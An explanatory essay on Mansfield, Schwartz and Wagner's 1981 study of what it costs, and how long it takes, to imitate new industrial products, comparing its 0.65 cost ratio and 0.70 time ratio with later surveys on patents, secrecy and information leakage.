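# Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner's 1981 estimate of the cost and time of imitation

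## What the study measured and how

Imitation cost is the money a firm spends to bring out its own version of a product that another firm introduced first. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner made the first systematic attempt to measure it in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981). They gathered figures on 48 new products from American firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, a legal imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original and took about 70 percent as long, though both figures varied widely between products.

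Edwin Mansfield (1930–1997) was an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who based much of his work on data he got directly from companies. Mark Schwartz had written a dissertation, *The imitation and diffusion of industrial innovations* (1978). Samuel Wagner had worked with Mansfield for a decade and had co-written *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971), a chapter on what new products cost and how long they take.

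### Why anyone needed the number

If rivals can copy a new product cheaply, why would a firm go to the expense of inventing it? The classic statement of the problem is from Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Arrow treated an invention as a piece of information and asked whether a competitive market would produce enough of it. An inventor who sells the information to one buyer has created a competitor, because that buyer can now reproduce it "at little or no cost". An inventor who keeps it and uses it in production gives part of it away regardless, and staff who change employers carry off more. The law can help, but only up to a point, since nobody can say exactly where one item of information ends and a similar one begins. So the inventor collects only some of what the invention is worth, and firms as a group spend too little on inventing. (Arrow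 had a second reason to expect this: research is risky, and firms have no good way to insure against its failure.)

Suppose a product costs $10 million to develop and a rival can copy it for $1 million. Once both firms sell it, competition pushes the price down towards a level at which the rival recovers its $1 million, and the first firm never recovers most of its $10 million. If the copy costs $9 million instead, the first firm is barely disadvantaged. The strength of the argument that imitation keeps innovators from recovering their costs therefore depends on how much copying costs, which can't be worked out from theory.

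Mansfield's 1996 survey, *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, contrasts Du Pont's nylon, which rivals would have found extremely difficult to imitate legally, with "me-too" products that a competitor can start making at little cost. The incentive to innovate depends on where ordinary products fall between these two, and anecdotes don't show that.

The 1981 article seems to have been the first to study imitation itself. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, wrote that economists had often made the point about incentives, but that nobody had tried to measure imitation costs or test what influences them. This is slightly too strong, because the 1996 survey describes a 1977 study in which Mansfield and co-authors tested, on about 20 innovations, why society often gains more from an innovation than the innovator does. The test held the cost of imitation constant, so they must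 have had some measure of it by then. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner returned to the subject in a 1982 book chapter, *Patents, imitation costs, and the rate of innovation*.

### Four quantities and two ratios

Mansfield restated the definitions in the 1984 paper and again, in almost the same words, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* (1986), which gives the fuller account of how the three economists collected their data.

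Imitation cost is everything the second firm spends to develop and introduce its version of the product. It includes applied research, product specification (settling what the product will be), building a pilot plant or prototype, investment in plant and equipment, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing. If the innovator holds a patent, imitation cost also includes the cost of inventing around the patent. Innovation cost is what the first firm spent to develop and introduce the original product. The cost ratio is imitation cost divided by innovation cost.

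Imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's applied research on the product, if it did any, to the day its version went on sale. Innovation time runs from the start of the innovator's applied research to the day the original went on sale. The time ratio is imitation time divided by innovation time.

These broad definitions affect how the results bear on Arrow's claim, which was about the cost of reproducing information. The cost ratio compares the whole expense of bringing a product to market, including the factory. An innovator might spend $4 million finding out what to make and another $6 million on a pilot plant, a production line and a launch. A rival that got all the knowledge free, but had to build and launch on the same scale, would still spend $6 million, for a cost ratio of 0.60. An average of 0.65 is therefore compatible with knowledge that leaks almost freely, and does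 not mean that two-thirds of the know-how has to be rediscovered. The broad measure is still the right one for the incentive to innovate, because a rival has to pay for the factory as well as the knowledge before it can take any sales.

The definitions behind the cost ratio also do not mention the cost of projects that firms abandon before they reach the market. An innovator has to pay for those as well as for the ones that succeed, while an imitator can wait and see what sells. When Mansfield and his co-authors estimated the returns to 17 industrial innovations in 1977, they included the cost of research that never led to a commercial product. If the innovation costs in the 1981 study exclude this expense, the ratio makes imitation look more expensive, relative to innovation, than it is for a firm running a portfolio of projects.

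### The forty-eight products

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner chose firms "more or less at random", in Mansfield's words, from the major companies in the four industries in the northeastern United States. They then chose products in the same loose way from those the firms had recently introduced. They didn't simply pick famous cases, though the sample was not a probability sample with a known response rate.

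The make-up of the sample appears in a Japanese review of research on copying by Nishimura (西村, 2018), in *コピーの実態* ("The Reality of Copying"), which also reproduces the article's main tables. Nineteen of the products were chemicals and 16 were drugs. Ten came from electronics and three from machinery. By date, five were from before 1960, 15 from the 1960s and 28 from 1970 to 1976. (For the middle group the Japanese text prints the single year 1960, which must be a slip for the decade.)

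The 48 products were more than trivial changes to existing goods. Thirty had cost more than $1 million according to the text that Nishimura summarises, or 28 according to the article's own table, and 12 had cost more than $5 million, in dollars of the 1970s and earlier. Patents covered about 70 percent of the products. In all but one case the imitator developed its version itself; in the other, it took a licence from the innovator. The ratios therefore describe firms that worked out a product largely for themselves, knowing that it could be done and usually with a finished example to look at.

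An imitator had already appeared for 34 of the 48 products, and the imitation figures for these come from actual experience. The innovating firms estimated the cost and time of imitation for the other 14, which nobody had yet copied. They also supplied the cost and time of the original innovation for all 48.

### How far to trust the figures

The firms themselves supplied all of these numbers. To work out an innovation cost from a project budget, someone had to decide how much of a shared laboratory belonged to the project and when the applied research began. For the older products, they also had to reconstruct events from many years before. Some of this error cancels out if one firm reports both the innovation and imitation costs, because counting overheads generously in both gives the same ratio as counting them sparingly in both. But Mansfield does not specify in either of his accounts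 whether the 34 sets of real imitation figures came from the imitators or from the innovators they had copied. An innovator can date a rival's launch precisely but can only guess at the rival's spending.

Inflation may also have raised the cost ratio, though not the time ratio. Imitators usually spend their money later than innovators, and prices rose quickly in the 1970s. Mansfield's price index in the 1984 paper shows the inputs to innovation costing about 101 percent more in 1979 than in 1969, or roughly 7 percent a year. Neither account of the imitation study mentions a correction for this. If the firms reported the dollars they spent at the time, and an imitator spent its money three years after the innovator, rising prices alone would have raised its cost ratio by about 23 percent, and a reported 0.65 would correspond to about 0.53 in constant dollars. The three-year gap is only an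 illustration, and the authors may well have adjusted for inflation without Mansfield mentioning it in a summary.

The 14 hypothetical imitators seem the weakest part of the design. A firm asked what it would cost someone else to copy its work has reason to overstate the figure, because a high one is flattering. It could also understate the cost if its engineers have forgotten how much an outsider would have to learn. Mansfield defends the estimates briefly, saying that the innovators provided detailed ones "that we regarded as reliable", but he describes no check on them.

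Fourteen products are 29 percent of the sample, so an error shared by all 14 would change the overall average by only 29 percent of that error. If every one of those firms had overstated its cost ratio by 0.20, which is a lot, the corrected average would be about 0.59 instead of 0.65.

Dropping the 14 products without imitators would also have distorted the results. Some were probably too new to have been copied, but others may have had no imitator because imitation was expensive, in which case a sample of only copied products would have made copying look cheaper than it generally is. Mansfield's finding that products with a higher cost ratio were less likely to attract an imitator within four years supports this. On balance, including the estimates seems better.

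The restriction to the Northeast probably matters less than it seems, because large chemical and drug companies sold nationally and their imitators could be anywhere. The mix of industries is a bigger limitation. Chemicals and drugs make up 35 of the 48 products (73 percent), and three machines are too few to represent the machinery industry. By design, the study also excluded small firms and new production processes. Processes could well behave differently, since a firm can often keep a process secret inside its factory, while anyone can buy a product and take it apart.

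Both times Mansfield describes the study, he includes the word "legally" in brackets. The figures cover a firm that respects patents and does not steal secrets. They don't measure what imitation would cost a thief, which would presumably often be less. Where theft is common, the ratios describe only the lawful part of the competition.

Mansfield ended the 1984 paper, which summarises the imitation study along with several others, by warning that the samples cover only certain industries and that the findings are not the last word. He also wrote that firms' answers to another set of questions in the imitation study, about whether they would have introduced their products without patents, had obvious limitations and deserved caution, but should shed some light on a topic "about which so little is known". The same could be said for the cost and time figures, because firms' own reports were the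 only data available and researchers would otherwise have had to keep guessing.

In a comment printed with Mansfield's 1984 paper, the economist George Eads sorted the work into two kinds, "neoclassical" work built on formal production functions and "pragmatic", ad hoc work. He put the imitation study in the second group and meant this as praise, because he thought that in such a young field simple correlations could still be surprising enough to make economists rethink their plans. Mansfield replied that a general theoretical framework lay behind all the empirical work, though the paper had not tried to assemble it. Eads's description is more useful for interpreting the study's two averages, because they summarise what happened to 48 products and don't come from a model that could be used to predict how they would change in another industry or decade.

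### Why a time ratio is not a lead

A firm with a new product mostly wants to know its lead, meaning how long it will have the market before a comparable product arrives. The lead can't be calculated from a time ratio of 0.70 alone, because imitation time is counted from when the imitator starts work. The calculation also requires the start delay, the gap between the day the innovator began and the day the imitator began.

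Let the innovator begin at month 0 and launch at month *T*, so that *T* is the innovation time. The imitator begins at month *d*, the start delay, and with a time ratio of *r* it needs *rT* months. It therefore launches at month *d* + *rT*. Subtracting the innovator's launch date gives

lead = (*d* + *rT*) − *T* = *d* − (1 − *r*)*T*

The formula follows from the study's definitions and is not one of its findings. The term (1 − *r*)*T* is the time the imitator saves by going second. If the innovation time is 24 months and the time ratio is 0.70, the imitator saves 7.2 months, and the lead is the start delay minus those 7.2 months.

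| When the imitator starts | Start delay (months) | Imitator's launch (month) | Innovator's lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months after the innovator's launch | 30 | 46.8 | 22.8 |
| On the day of the launch | 24 | 40.8 | 16.8 |
| Halfway through the innovator's project | 12 | 28.8 | 4.8 |
| At month 7.2 | 7.2 | 24.0 | 0 |
| At month 3 | 3 | 19.8 | −4.2 |

All five rows have the same time ratio, but the innovator's lead ranges from almost two years to below zero. In the last row, the rival starts after the innovator but sells first. A time ratio of 70 percent means that the innovator keeps the market for 70 percent of its development time only if the rival begins work on launch day, as in the second row.

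The lead also depends on the time ratio. If the innovator takes 24 months and the imitator starts on launch day, a ratio of 0.40 gives a lead of 9.6 months and a ratio of 1.00 gives a lead of 24 months. About half of the products in the sample had ratios outside this range. When the ratio is above 1.00, the lead is longer than the imitator's delay in starting, because the imitator takes longer than the innovator did.

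The table holds the time ratio at 0.70 whenever the imitator starts, which is unlikely to be right. A rival that begins on launch day can buy the product and study it. One that begins a year earlier has only rumours and perhaps a published patent to go on, and will probably work more slowly. If starting at month 12 raised the ratio to 0.90, the lead would be 9.6 months instead of 4.8. Mansfield's accounts give the time ratios but not the dates on which the imitators began, so nobody can work out from them how strongly the ratio is related to the start date, or what the average lead was.

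The study's one piece of direct evidence on the innovator's lead is whether a copy had reached the market within four years of the original's introduction. How late rivals start on a copy depends partly on how soon they find out about the original project. A few years later, Mansfield asked a different, larger group of firms how soon rivals find out.

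## What made imitation cheap or expensive

The average cost ratio of 0.65 and the average time ratio of 0.70 are poor guides to any single product. About half of the 48 products had a cost ratio below 0.40 or above 0.90, and about half had a time ratio below 0.40 or above 1.00. Nishimura reprints both distributions:

| Cost ratio | Products | Time ratio | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 4 | Below 0.30 | 6 |
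| 0.20–0.39 | 5 | 0.30–0.49 | 11 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 9 | 0.50–0.69 | 12 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 13 | 0.70–0.89 | 5 |
| 0.80–0.99 | 10 | 0.90–1.09 | 7 |
| 1.00 and over | 7 | 1.10 and over | 7 |

Four of the copies cost less than a fifth of what the original had cost, and seven cost at least as much as the original. Later writers have sometimes understated this spread. *The impact of the patent system on the social welfare*, for example, cites the 1981 study and two later ones for a cost ratio "between 0.4 and 0.9", but about half of the 1981 products fell outside that range.

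Cost and time also differ at the top end, where copies could apparently take far longer than the original but seldom cost far more. If every other product is placed in the middle of its band, an overall average of 0.65 means the seven most expensive copies averaged about 1.00 times the innovator's cost. The same rough arithmetic puts the seven slowest copies at about 1.4 times the innovator's time.

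The correlation between the two ratios was about 0.8, so products that were expensive to copy were usually slow to copy as well. Differences in how hard the products were to copy must have mattered more than differences in how much imitators spent to finish sooner. A firm can often shorten a project by spending more on it, and if that had been the main difference between the imitators, the quick copies would have been the expensive ones.

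### Industry and size explain little

Most of the spread does not come from mixing four industries or from mixing small projects with large ones. The last column below is an approximation that puts each product in the middle of its band and counts the top band as 1.00.

| Group | Products | Cost ratio below 0.80 | Time ratio below 0.70 | Approximate average cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 19 | 63% | 58% | 0.66 |
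| Drugs | 16 | 63% | 69% | 0.66 |
| Electronics and machinery | 13 | 69% | 54% | 0.64 |
| Innovation cost under $1 million | 20 | 70% | 65% | 0.65 |
| Innovation cost $1 million or more | 28 | 61% | 57% | 0.66 |

Nishimura concludes from these percentages that electronics and machinery were cheap to copy, that drugs were quick to copy, and that more expensive innovations were costlier and slower to copy. The samples are too small to support these conclusions. If one electronics product had fallen on the other side of the 0.80 cutoff, that group's figure would have been 62 percent, slightly below the other two. The result for size also depends on the cutoff. The ordering reverses at 0.40, where 21 percent of the expensive innovations had a cost ratio below the cutoff, compared with 15 percent of the cheaper ones.

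So the variation was mostly within industries, and the explanation has to come from the individual products and the firms that made them.

### Know-how

Seven products cost at least as much to copy as to invent, even though the imitators knew from the start that the products could be made. Mansfield says that in a substantial percentage of these cases the innovator was technically ahead of its rivals in the field, and he rules out the explanation that the imitators were building something better. The innovator's lead often came from know-how gained through long experience with related products and processes. Patents don't disclose this know-how, and rivals can't easily obtain it, at least for a time.

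Know-how can raise the cost ratio in two ways, by making the copy more expensive and by making the original cheaper. For example, a chemical company that has run similar reactions for ten years has already learned which temperatures to avoid by ruining batches of other products, and that expense does not appear in the new compound's innovation cost. A rival's chemists can buy the compound and identify it within weeks, but they may still have to ruin many batches to learn the same thing.

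A cost ratio above 1.00 therefore depends partly on the two firms involved. A different imitator with the same ten years of experience might have copied the same compound for much less.

Know-how is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. Mansfield doesn't say how many of the seven cases involved know-how or how the three economists established that it did, and firms probably like to attribute a rival's difficulties to their own expertise. The economists also didn't include know-how among the factors they tested statistically.

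### Three factors behind the cost ratio

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner used a regression, which estimates how much each factor matters while holding the others constant, to explain why the cost ratio varied. In the 1984 paper, Mansfield writes that three factors could explain much of the variation: the share of the innovation cost spent on research, whether the product was a drug under US Food and Drug Administration rules, and whether the innovation was a new use for an existing material that another firm had patented.

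Mansfield's summary leaves out the coefficients. Nishimura gives them as −0.684 percent for the research share, 31 percent for FDA regulation and −53.6 percent for the new use of a patented material, without a constant term or standard errors. The percent signs are ambiguous. The most natural reading takes them as percentage points of the cost ratio:

cost ratio = constant − 0.684 × research share + 0.31 (if an FDA-regulated drug) − 0.536 (if a new use of another firm's patented material)

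Suppose two products each cost $10 million to develop and introduce and differ only in the share spent on research, which is 10 percent for one and 40 percent for the other. On this reading, the cost ratio of the research-heavy product is lower by 0.684 × 0.30, or about 0.21, which saves an imitator about $2.1 million. FDA regulation would add $3.1 million to the imitator's cost, and a new use of a patented material would subtract $5.4 million. If the last two effects are instead percentages of the ratio itself, they are smaller. Starting from a ratio of 0.65, FDA regulation would add 0.20 and the new use would subtract 0.35.

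The negative sign on research makes sense, because research is the part of the innovator's work that an imitator can most easily skip. Suppose an imitator has to spend a fraction *a* of what the innovator spent on research and a fraction *b* of what it spent on everything else, such as the pilot plant, the factory and the launch. With a research share of *s*,

cost ratio = *as* + *b*(1 − *s*) = *b* − (*b* − *a*)*s*

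The coefficient on the research share is then −(*b* − *a*), so *b* exceeds *a* by 0.684. If imitators paid 90 percent of the innovator's other costs, they paid only about 22 percent of its research costs. Research costs can't be negative, so imitators must have paid at least 68 percent of the other costs. This simple model fits Arrow's worry that others can obtain knowledge at little cost.

Differences in bookkeeping could produce much the same coefficient, because the research share and the cost ratio have the same denominator, the innovation cost. Suppose an innovator reports $2 million of research and $8 million of other costs, and its imitator spends $6 million. The research share is 20 percent and the cost ratio is 0.60. If the innovator had decided that the project began two years earlier, and had counted another $2 million of research, the share would have been 33 percent and the ratio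 0.50. The imitation is the same in both versions, but a line through them has a slope of −0.75, close to the reported −0.684. Some of the estimated effect may come from choices like this, though I still expect the true effect to be negative.

The coefficient on FDA regulation is positive, presumably because an imitator had to run clinical trials to show that its own version was safe and effective. The figure therefore depends on the law at the time. In 1984 the Hatch–Waxman Act let makers of generic drugs rely largely on the original manufacturer's trials, which removed much of the cost for exact copies.

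Drugs had about the same average cost ratio as chemicals, even though regulation added so much to the ratio. The regression estimates regulation's effect among products with equal research shares, and drugs may well have had higher shares than chemicals. A research share 45 percentage points higher would cancel the whole effect of regulation (31 ÷ 0.684), and a smaller gap would cancel part of it.

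When an innovation is a new use of a patented material, the innovator has found an application for something that it did not invent and that other firms may be able to buy. The most obvious imitator is the owner of the patent, which has very little left to develop because it already knows the material and may be making it. It is not clear from either summary how many of the 48 products were of this type, and a coefficient based on three or four products could easily be far off.

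### What patents added

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner asked the firms how much patents had raised the cost of imitating the patented products, and the median answer was 11 percent. At the average cost ratio of 0.65, imitating an innovation that cost $10 million would cost $6.5 million with a patent and about $5.9 million without one. The extra $0.6 million would usually not deter a rival that was willing to spend $5.9 million.

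The median hides a handful of patents that mattered a great deal. Mansfield gives the distribution for 33 products:

| Increase in imitation cost due to patents | Products |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 13 |
| 10–19% | 10 |
| 20–49% | 4 |
| 50–99% | 0 |
| 100–199% | 3 |
| 200% and over | 3 |

Patents raised the cost of imitation by less than 20 percent for 23 of the 33 products and at least doubled it for six. No product had an increase between 50 and 99 percent. Patents seem to have been either a minor or a serious obstacle, depending perhaps on whether a rival could find another way to make the same thing.

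The effect of patents on imitation cost varied more by industry than the cost ratio did. The median increase was about 30 percent in prescription drugs, 10 percent in chemicals and 7 percent in electronics and machinery. Mansfield explains the figure for drugs by the fact that, without a patent, a rival could often work out a new drug's composition and start making it quickly and cheaply. If the cost ratio was 0.65 with a patent, a 30 percent increase implies that it would have been 0.50 without one.

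The three economists also asked about the products that had no patents. Firms estimated that a patent would have raised the cost of copying these by a median of only 6 percent, which helps to explain why they had not patented them. For two of the products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and faster. Their makers had kept the essential information secret, and a patent would have required them to publish some of it. The firms judged that this disclosure would have helped rivals more than having to work around the patent would have hindered them.

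Rivals had imitated 60 percent of the patented, successful innovations within four years of their introduction. Mansfield thought economic theorists should take this figure seriously, because their models sometimes assumed that an innovator collects all the benefits of an innovation and can ignore imitation. The figure contradicts the idea that a patent guarantees a monopoly until it expires, but it doesn't measure how much protection patents gave, because Mansfield doesn't report the imitation rate for similar products without patents.

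The firms believed that patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations. For about 15 percent, they estimated a delay of four years or more. Nishimura adds that in drugs, patents delayed entry by at least two years for 25 percent of the products. Like the cost figures, these estimates suggest that patents had little effect in most cases and a very large effect in a few.

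Firms said they would not have introduced about half of their patented innovations without patent protection, which is surprising if patents usually had so little effect. Most of those innovations were drugs. Outside the drug industry, the lack of a patent would have affected less than a quarter of patented innovations. Even if all 16 drugs in the sample had patents, firms must have said that about 12 of them depended on patent protection to bring the overall share up to half. This gives a rough estimate for drugs alone of three-quarters of patented products or more.

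If a drug's expected profit is already small, a 30 percent increase in a rival's costs might decide whether the drug is worth developing, and a few years of delay would matter even more. But drug companies also had a commercial interest in strong patents, and they risked nothing by telling an economist that they depended on them. I find the other industries' answers more believable, because firms there had less reason to play down the value of patents they were paying for.

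In *Unauthorized Use of Intellectual Property* (1993), Mansfield repeated the cost figures and warned that considerably weakening intellectual property rights could push investment in new products far below the level best for society.

Firms kept innovating even when rivals could copy their products for two-thirds of the original cost, sometimes because the rivals faced another barrier, such as the lack of a well-known brand. More often, according to Mansfield, the innovators expected to profit even if imitators arrived within a few years.

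### Entry and concentration

Imitators should enter sooner when a product is cheaper to copy, if the expected profit is the same. But an innovator that knows its product is easy to copy may weaken this connection by setting a low price to discourage imitators. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner tested the connection with a logit analysis, a form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, on successful products that had been on the market for at least four years. Products with higher cost ratios were less likely to have been imitated within four years.

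Nishimura gives the coefficient as 3.92, again with a percent sign, for the odds that no imitator enters within four years. If it is an ordinary logit coefficient and the cost ratio is expressed as a fraction, raising the ratio from 0.40 to 0.90 would divide the odds of entry by about seven (*e* to the power of 3.92 × 0.50). A product with an 80 percent chance of attracting an imitator at the lower ratio would then have a 36 percent chance at the higher one.

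The direction of the result is believable, but its size is less trustworthy. The test used fewer than 48 products, and part of the connection could come from the innovators' own estimates for the 14 products that nobody had copied. A firm whose product has gone uncopied for five years could reasonably infer that copying it must be expensive, and might therefore estimate a high cost ratio. Testing only products that rivals eventually copied, some before and some after the four-year mark, would avoid this problem but leave even fewer cases.

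The evidence on concentration, the degree to which a few large firms dominate an industry, is weaker still. Industries where imitation was cheap tended to be less concentrated, and Mansfield calls the relationship "surprisingly close". He suggested that differences in how easily technology passes between firms might explain much more of the variation in concentration than economists generally assumed. Nishimura reports a coefficient of 61.5 on an industry's average cost ratio. If concentration is the percentage of sales held by the four largest firms, an increase of 0.10 in the average ratio is associated with an increase of about six percentage points in concentration.

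Yet the broad industry groups in the sample had nearly identical average cost ratios, between about 0.64 and 0.66. A difference of 0.02 would account for little more than one percentage point of concentration. The regression presumably used narrower industries, so each average would have rested on only a few of the 48 products. Causation could also run the other way, since outsiders have little chance to build the know-how they need to imitate when a few firms dominate an industry.

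Mansfield had separate evidence on how new products affect concentration, from 24 firms in the chemical, petroleum, steel and drug industries. Fewer than half of the product innovations he asked about had increased the share of the four largest firms, and the proportion was particularly low in drugs. Low imitation costs could explain the overall result, but they do not explain the drug result well, because imitating a drug cost about as much, relative to the original, as imitating a chemical.

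## What later surveys found

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner compared the cost of copying a particular product with the cost of creating it. None of the later studies discussed here repeats that design. An American survey and a Swiss one come closest, because in both, managers estimated the usual cost and time of duplicating a rival's innovation. Mansfield later studied how soon rivals learn about a project and how much a firm saves by building on technology from outside. Other researchers have measured how long copies take to reach the market, but not the cost of copying.

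### Asking managers about the usual case

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues reported the American survey, often called the Yale survey, in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987). They collected answers from 650 research managers in 130 manufacturing industries, using questions modelled partly on the 1981 study. The managers described their industry rather than their own firm, so they did not have to reveal company secrets. They chose ranges for the cost and time of duplicating a competitor's innovation, with separate answers for major and typical innovations and for patented and unpatented ones. The duplicate had to be good enough, and early enough, to have a significant effect on the market.

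Harabi's *Innovation versus Imitation* (1991) used the same four categories in a 1988 survey of 358 Swiss firms. In the table below, the Yale rows cover only products and show the band that contains the median industry. The Swiss rows show medians for products and processes together.

| Study and type of innovation | Cost ratio | Cost band (% of innovator's R&D cost) | Time ratio | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
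| 1981 study, all 48 products (averages) | 0.65 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Yale survey, major patented | – | 76–100 | – | 1–3 years |
| Yale survey, major unpatented | – | 51–75 | – | 1–3 years |
| Yale survey, typical patented | – | 51–75 | – | 1–3 years |
| Yale survey, typical unpatented | – | 26–50 | – | 6–12 months |
| Swiss survey, major patented | 0.80 | – | – | 24 months |
| Swiss survey, major unpatented | 0.50 | – | – | 16 months |
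| Swiss survey, typical patented | 0.70 | – | – | 18 months |
| Swiss survey, typical unpatented | 0.40 | – | – | 10 months |

Both surveys support the finding that copying usually costs less than innovating, and the Swiss figures are close to the 1981 average. About 70 percent of the 1981 products had patents. With the same proportion of patents, the Swiss medians would average roughly 0.61 if every innovation were typical and 0.71 if every one were major.

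The surveys also show that major innovations are harder to copy, which the 1981 study could not show because it sorted products by cost rather than importance. In the Swiss figures, a major innovation adds 0.10 to the cost ratio and six months to the imitation time. In the Yale survey, 42 of 127 industries reported that duplicating a major patented product would cost more than the original R&D or could not be done in time. Only five gave either answer for a typical unpatented product. The 1981 study found almost no difference between cheap and expensive innovations, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the surveys, since even a routine new chemical can need an expensive plant.

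Levin and colleagues found that the cost of duplication varied so much within industries that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1 percent level. This matches the 1981 result that industry explained little of the variation in the cost ratio. However, the time needed for duplication differed significantly between industries in seven of the eight categories. The 1981 sample was probably too small to detect these differences.

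The Yale survey also covered production processes, which the 1981 study left out. The costs and times of duplicating processes had much the same distribution as those for products, although products were usually slightly cheaper and quicker to duplicate. One might expect a larger gap, since processes are easier to keep secret.

### Copying the research or copying the whole project

The Yale bands are percentages of the innovator's R&D cost, whereas the 1981 cost ratio also includes the factory and the launch. To compare them, one needs to know how much of an innovation's cost is R&D. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, gives a breakdown for new products that 50 American firms introduced in 1985:

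| Stage | Share of innovation cost |
|---|---|
| Applied research | 18% |
| Product specification | 8% |
| Prototype or pilot plant | 17% |
| Tooling, equipment and facilities | 23% |
| Manufacturing start-up | 17% |
| Marketing start-up | 17% |

If the first three stages count as R&D, then R&D makes up 43 percent of the total cost. A rival that paid nothing for R&D but repeated the other stages at full cost would have a cost ratio of 0.57. The 1981 average of 0.65 would then leave only 0.08 for R&D, about a fifth of what the innovator had spent on it. The Yale managers thought that duplicating most kinds of innovation would take more than half of the innovator's R&D cost.

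Imitators may also save on the later stages, which could reconcile the two. If a rival paid 63 percent of the R&D cost, the middle of the 51–75 band, it would need to build and launch its version for about a third less than the innovator to reach 0.65 overall. That seems possible for a firm that already has a suitable factory and can see which customers are buying. The managers may also have exaggerated how hard their industry's innovations are to copy, or been thinking of harder ones. The cost shares used in this calculation come from a different sample, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

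### Patents, secrecy and a head start

In the 1981 study, patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent. The later surveys suggest a much larger effect. In the Swiss survey, patents raised the cost ratio from 0.50 to 0.80 for major innovations (60 percent) and from 0.40 to 0.70 for typical ones (75 percent).

Levin and colleagues found that patents raised imitation costs by 40 percentage points for drugs, 25 to 30 for chemicals and 7 to 15 for electronics. They considered this consistent with the 1981 study, and reported its results as 30, 20 and 7 percentage points. But Mansfield gives the figure for chemicals as 10, and describes all three as percentage increases in imitation cost. A 30 percent increase that raises the ratio of imitation cost to innovation cost from 0.50 to 0.65 is only 15 percentage points. The studies therefore agree on which industries benefit most from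 patents, but it is unclear whether they agree on how much.

Part of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. In 1981, firms estimated how much a patent had added to the cost of copying a particular product. In the later surveys, managers gave one figure for patented innovations and another for unpatented ones, and they may have had different kinds of innovation in mind for each. If firms tend to patent their more novel work, a patented innovation would be harder to copy even without its patent. The 1981 figure therefore seems the better estimate of how much a patent itself adds to the cost.

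The Yale survey also found cases in which patents made copying easier, as the 1981 study had for two products. Depending on the category, two to 14 industries reported that patents reduced the cost or time of duplication. Many of these industries also complained that patent documents disclose too much.

The managers then rated several ways of protecting an innovation, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective):

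| Means of protection | Products | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and service efforts | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Patents to prevent duplication | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 |

Among the 18 industries with at least ten managers, drugs was the only one in which a majority rated product patents above every alternative. Mansfield found a similar result among 100 firms in *Patents and Innovation* (1986). Firms in drugs and chemicals judged patents essential for at least 30 percent of their inventions. Makers of office equipment, motor vehicles, rubber and textiles said they would have developed and introduced all of theirs without patents. This fits the 1981 finding that most of the innovations that depended on patents were drugs.

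The ratings also give some support to Mansfield's argument about know-how, since "moving down the learning curve" means cutting costs through production experience. Yet managers who rated lead time or learning highly did not generally report that duplication was slow or expensive, and any correlations were below 0.15. Levin and colleagues suggest that a head start can be profitable even when rivals can copy quickly and cheaply. If so, a low cost ratio deters innovation less than Arrow's argument implies.

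A low cost ratio also doesn't help firms that are unable to imitate. In the median industry in the Yale survey, three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation and six to ten could duplicate a typical one. Harabi's medians were three for major innovations and five or six for typical ones.

### When the imitator matters more than the product

The 1988 article also provides evidence on whether the low cost of imitation depends on the product or on the firm copying it. Mansfield matched 30 American firms with 30 Japanese firms of similar size in the same industry. Each firm reported the average time and money it had spent on new products between 1975 and 1985, separating those based on its own technology from those based on technology developed elsewhere. Many products in the second group imitated other firms' products in important respects.

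Japanese firms took about 25 percent less time and spent about 50 percent less money when they used outside technology than when they used their own. American firms took almost as long and spent almost as much with outside technology as with their own. The American firms saved time and money during development, but getting the product to market took longer and cost about as much. Mansfield attributed this partly to how the firms competed. The Japanese more often adapted the product technically and reduced its production cost, while the Americans spent heavily on marketing.

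The American result and the 1981 averages can both be correct because they use different baselines. The 1981 study compared the cost of imitation with what the original innovator spent, and the 1988 study compared it with what the imitating firm spent on its own other products. Suppose a firm usually spends $4 million on a product of its own, then spends $3.9 million copying a product that cost a rival $6 million. The 1981 method gives a cost ratio of 0.65, while the 1988 method shows a saving of under 3 percent.

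These figures are probably more reliable than many of those in the 1981 study, because every firm reported its own spending. They suggest that a cost ratio measured among American firms needs some adjustment before it is applied to imitators elsewhere.

### How soon rivals find out

A firm can't start imitating a new product or process until it knows about it. Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) reports answers from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the result worked within about a year.

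Nishimura adds that about 20 percent of development decisions leaked in under six months, and that news of products spread faster than news of processes. Drug companies kept their decisions comparatively quiet, but the details of their finished innovations were always out within 18 months. Information spread through suppliers, customers and patent applications, and rivals could also learn by taking the product apart.

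These delays can be used as the start delay in the first section's formula, where the lead is the start delay minus the time the imitator saves by going second. The table is based on a time ratio of 0.70, a development decision at month 0 and a rival that starts as soon as it has the information. The year it takes a rival to get detailed knowledge is assumed to start at the launch. If it starts at the end of development instead, the leads in the last row are shorter.

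| When the rival starts | Lead, 24-month project | Lead, 48-month project |
|---|---|---|
| On news of the decision, at month 12 | 4.8 months | −2.4 months |
| On news of the decision, at month 18 | 10.8 months | 3.6 months |
| On learning the details, 12 months after launch | 28.8 months | 45.6 months |

A long project gives the innovator less protection against a rival that hears about it early, because the rival has longer to catch up. But the first two rows probably understate the lead, because a rival with no product to study may save little or no time. If it saves none, the lead equals the start delay of 12 to 18 months, however long the project takes. Any applied research before the decision would lengthen the lead further. Some rivals will also hear the news and decide to wait.

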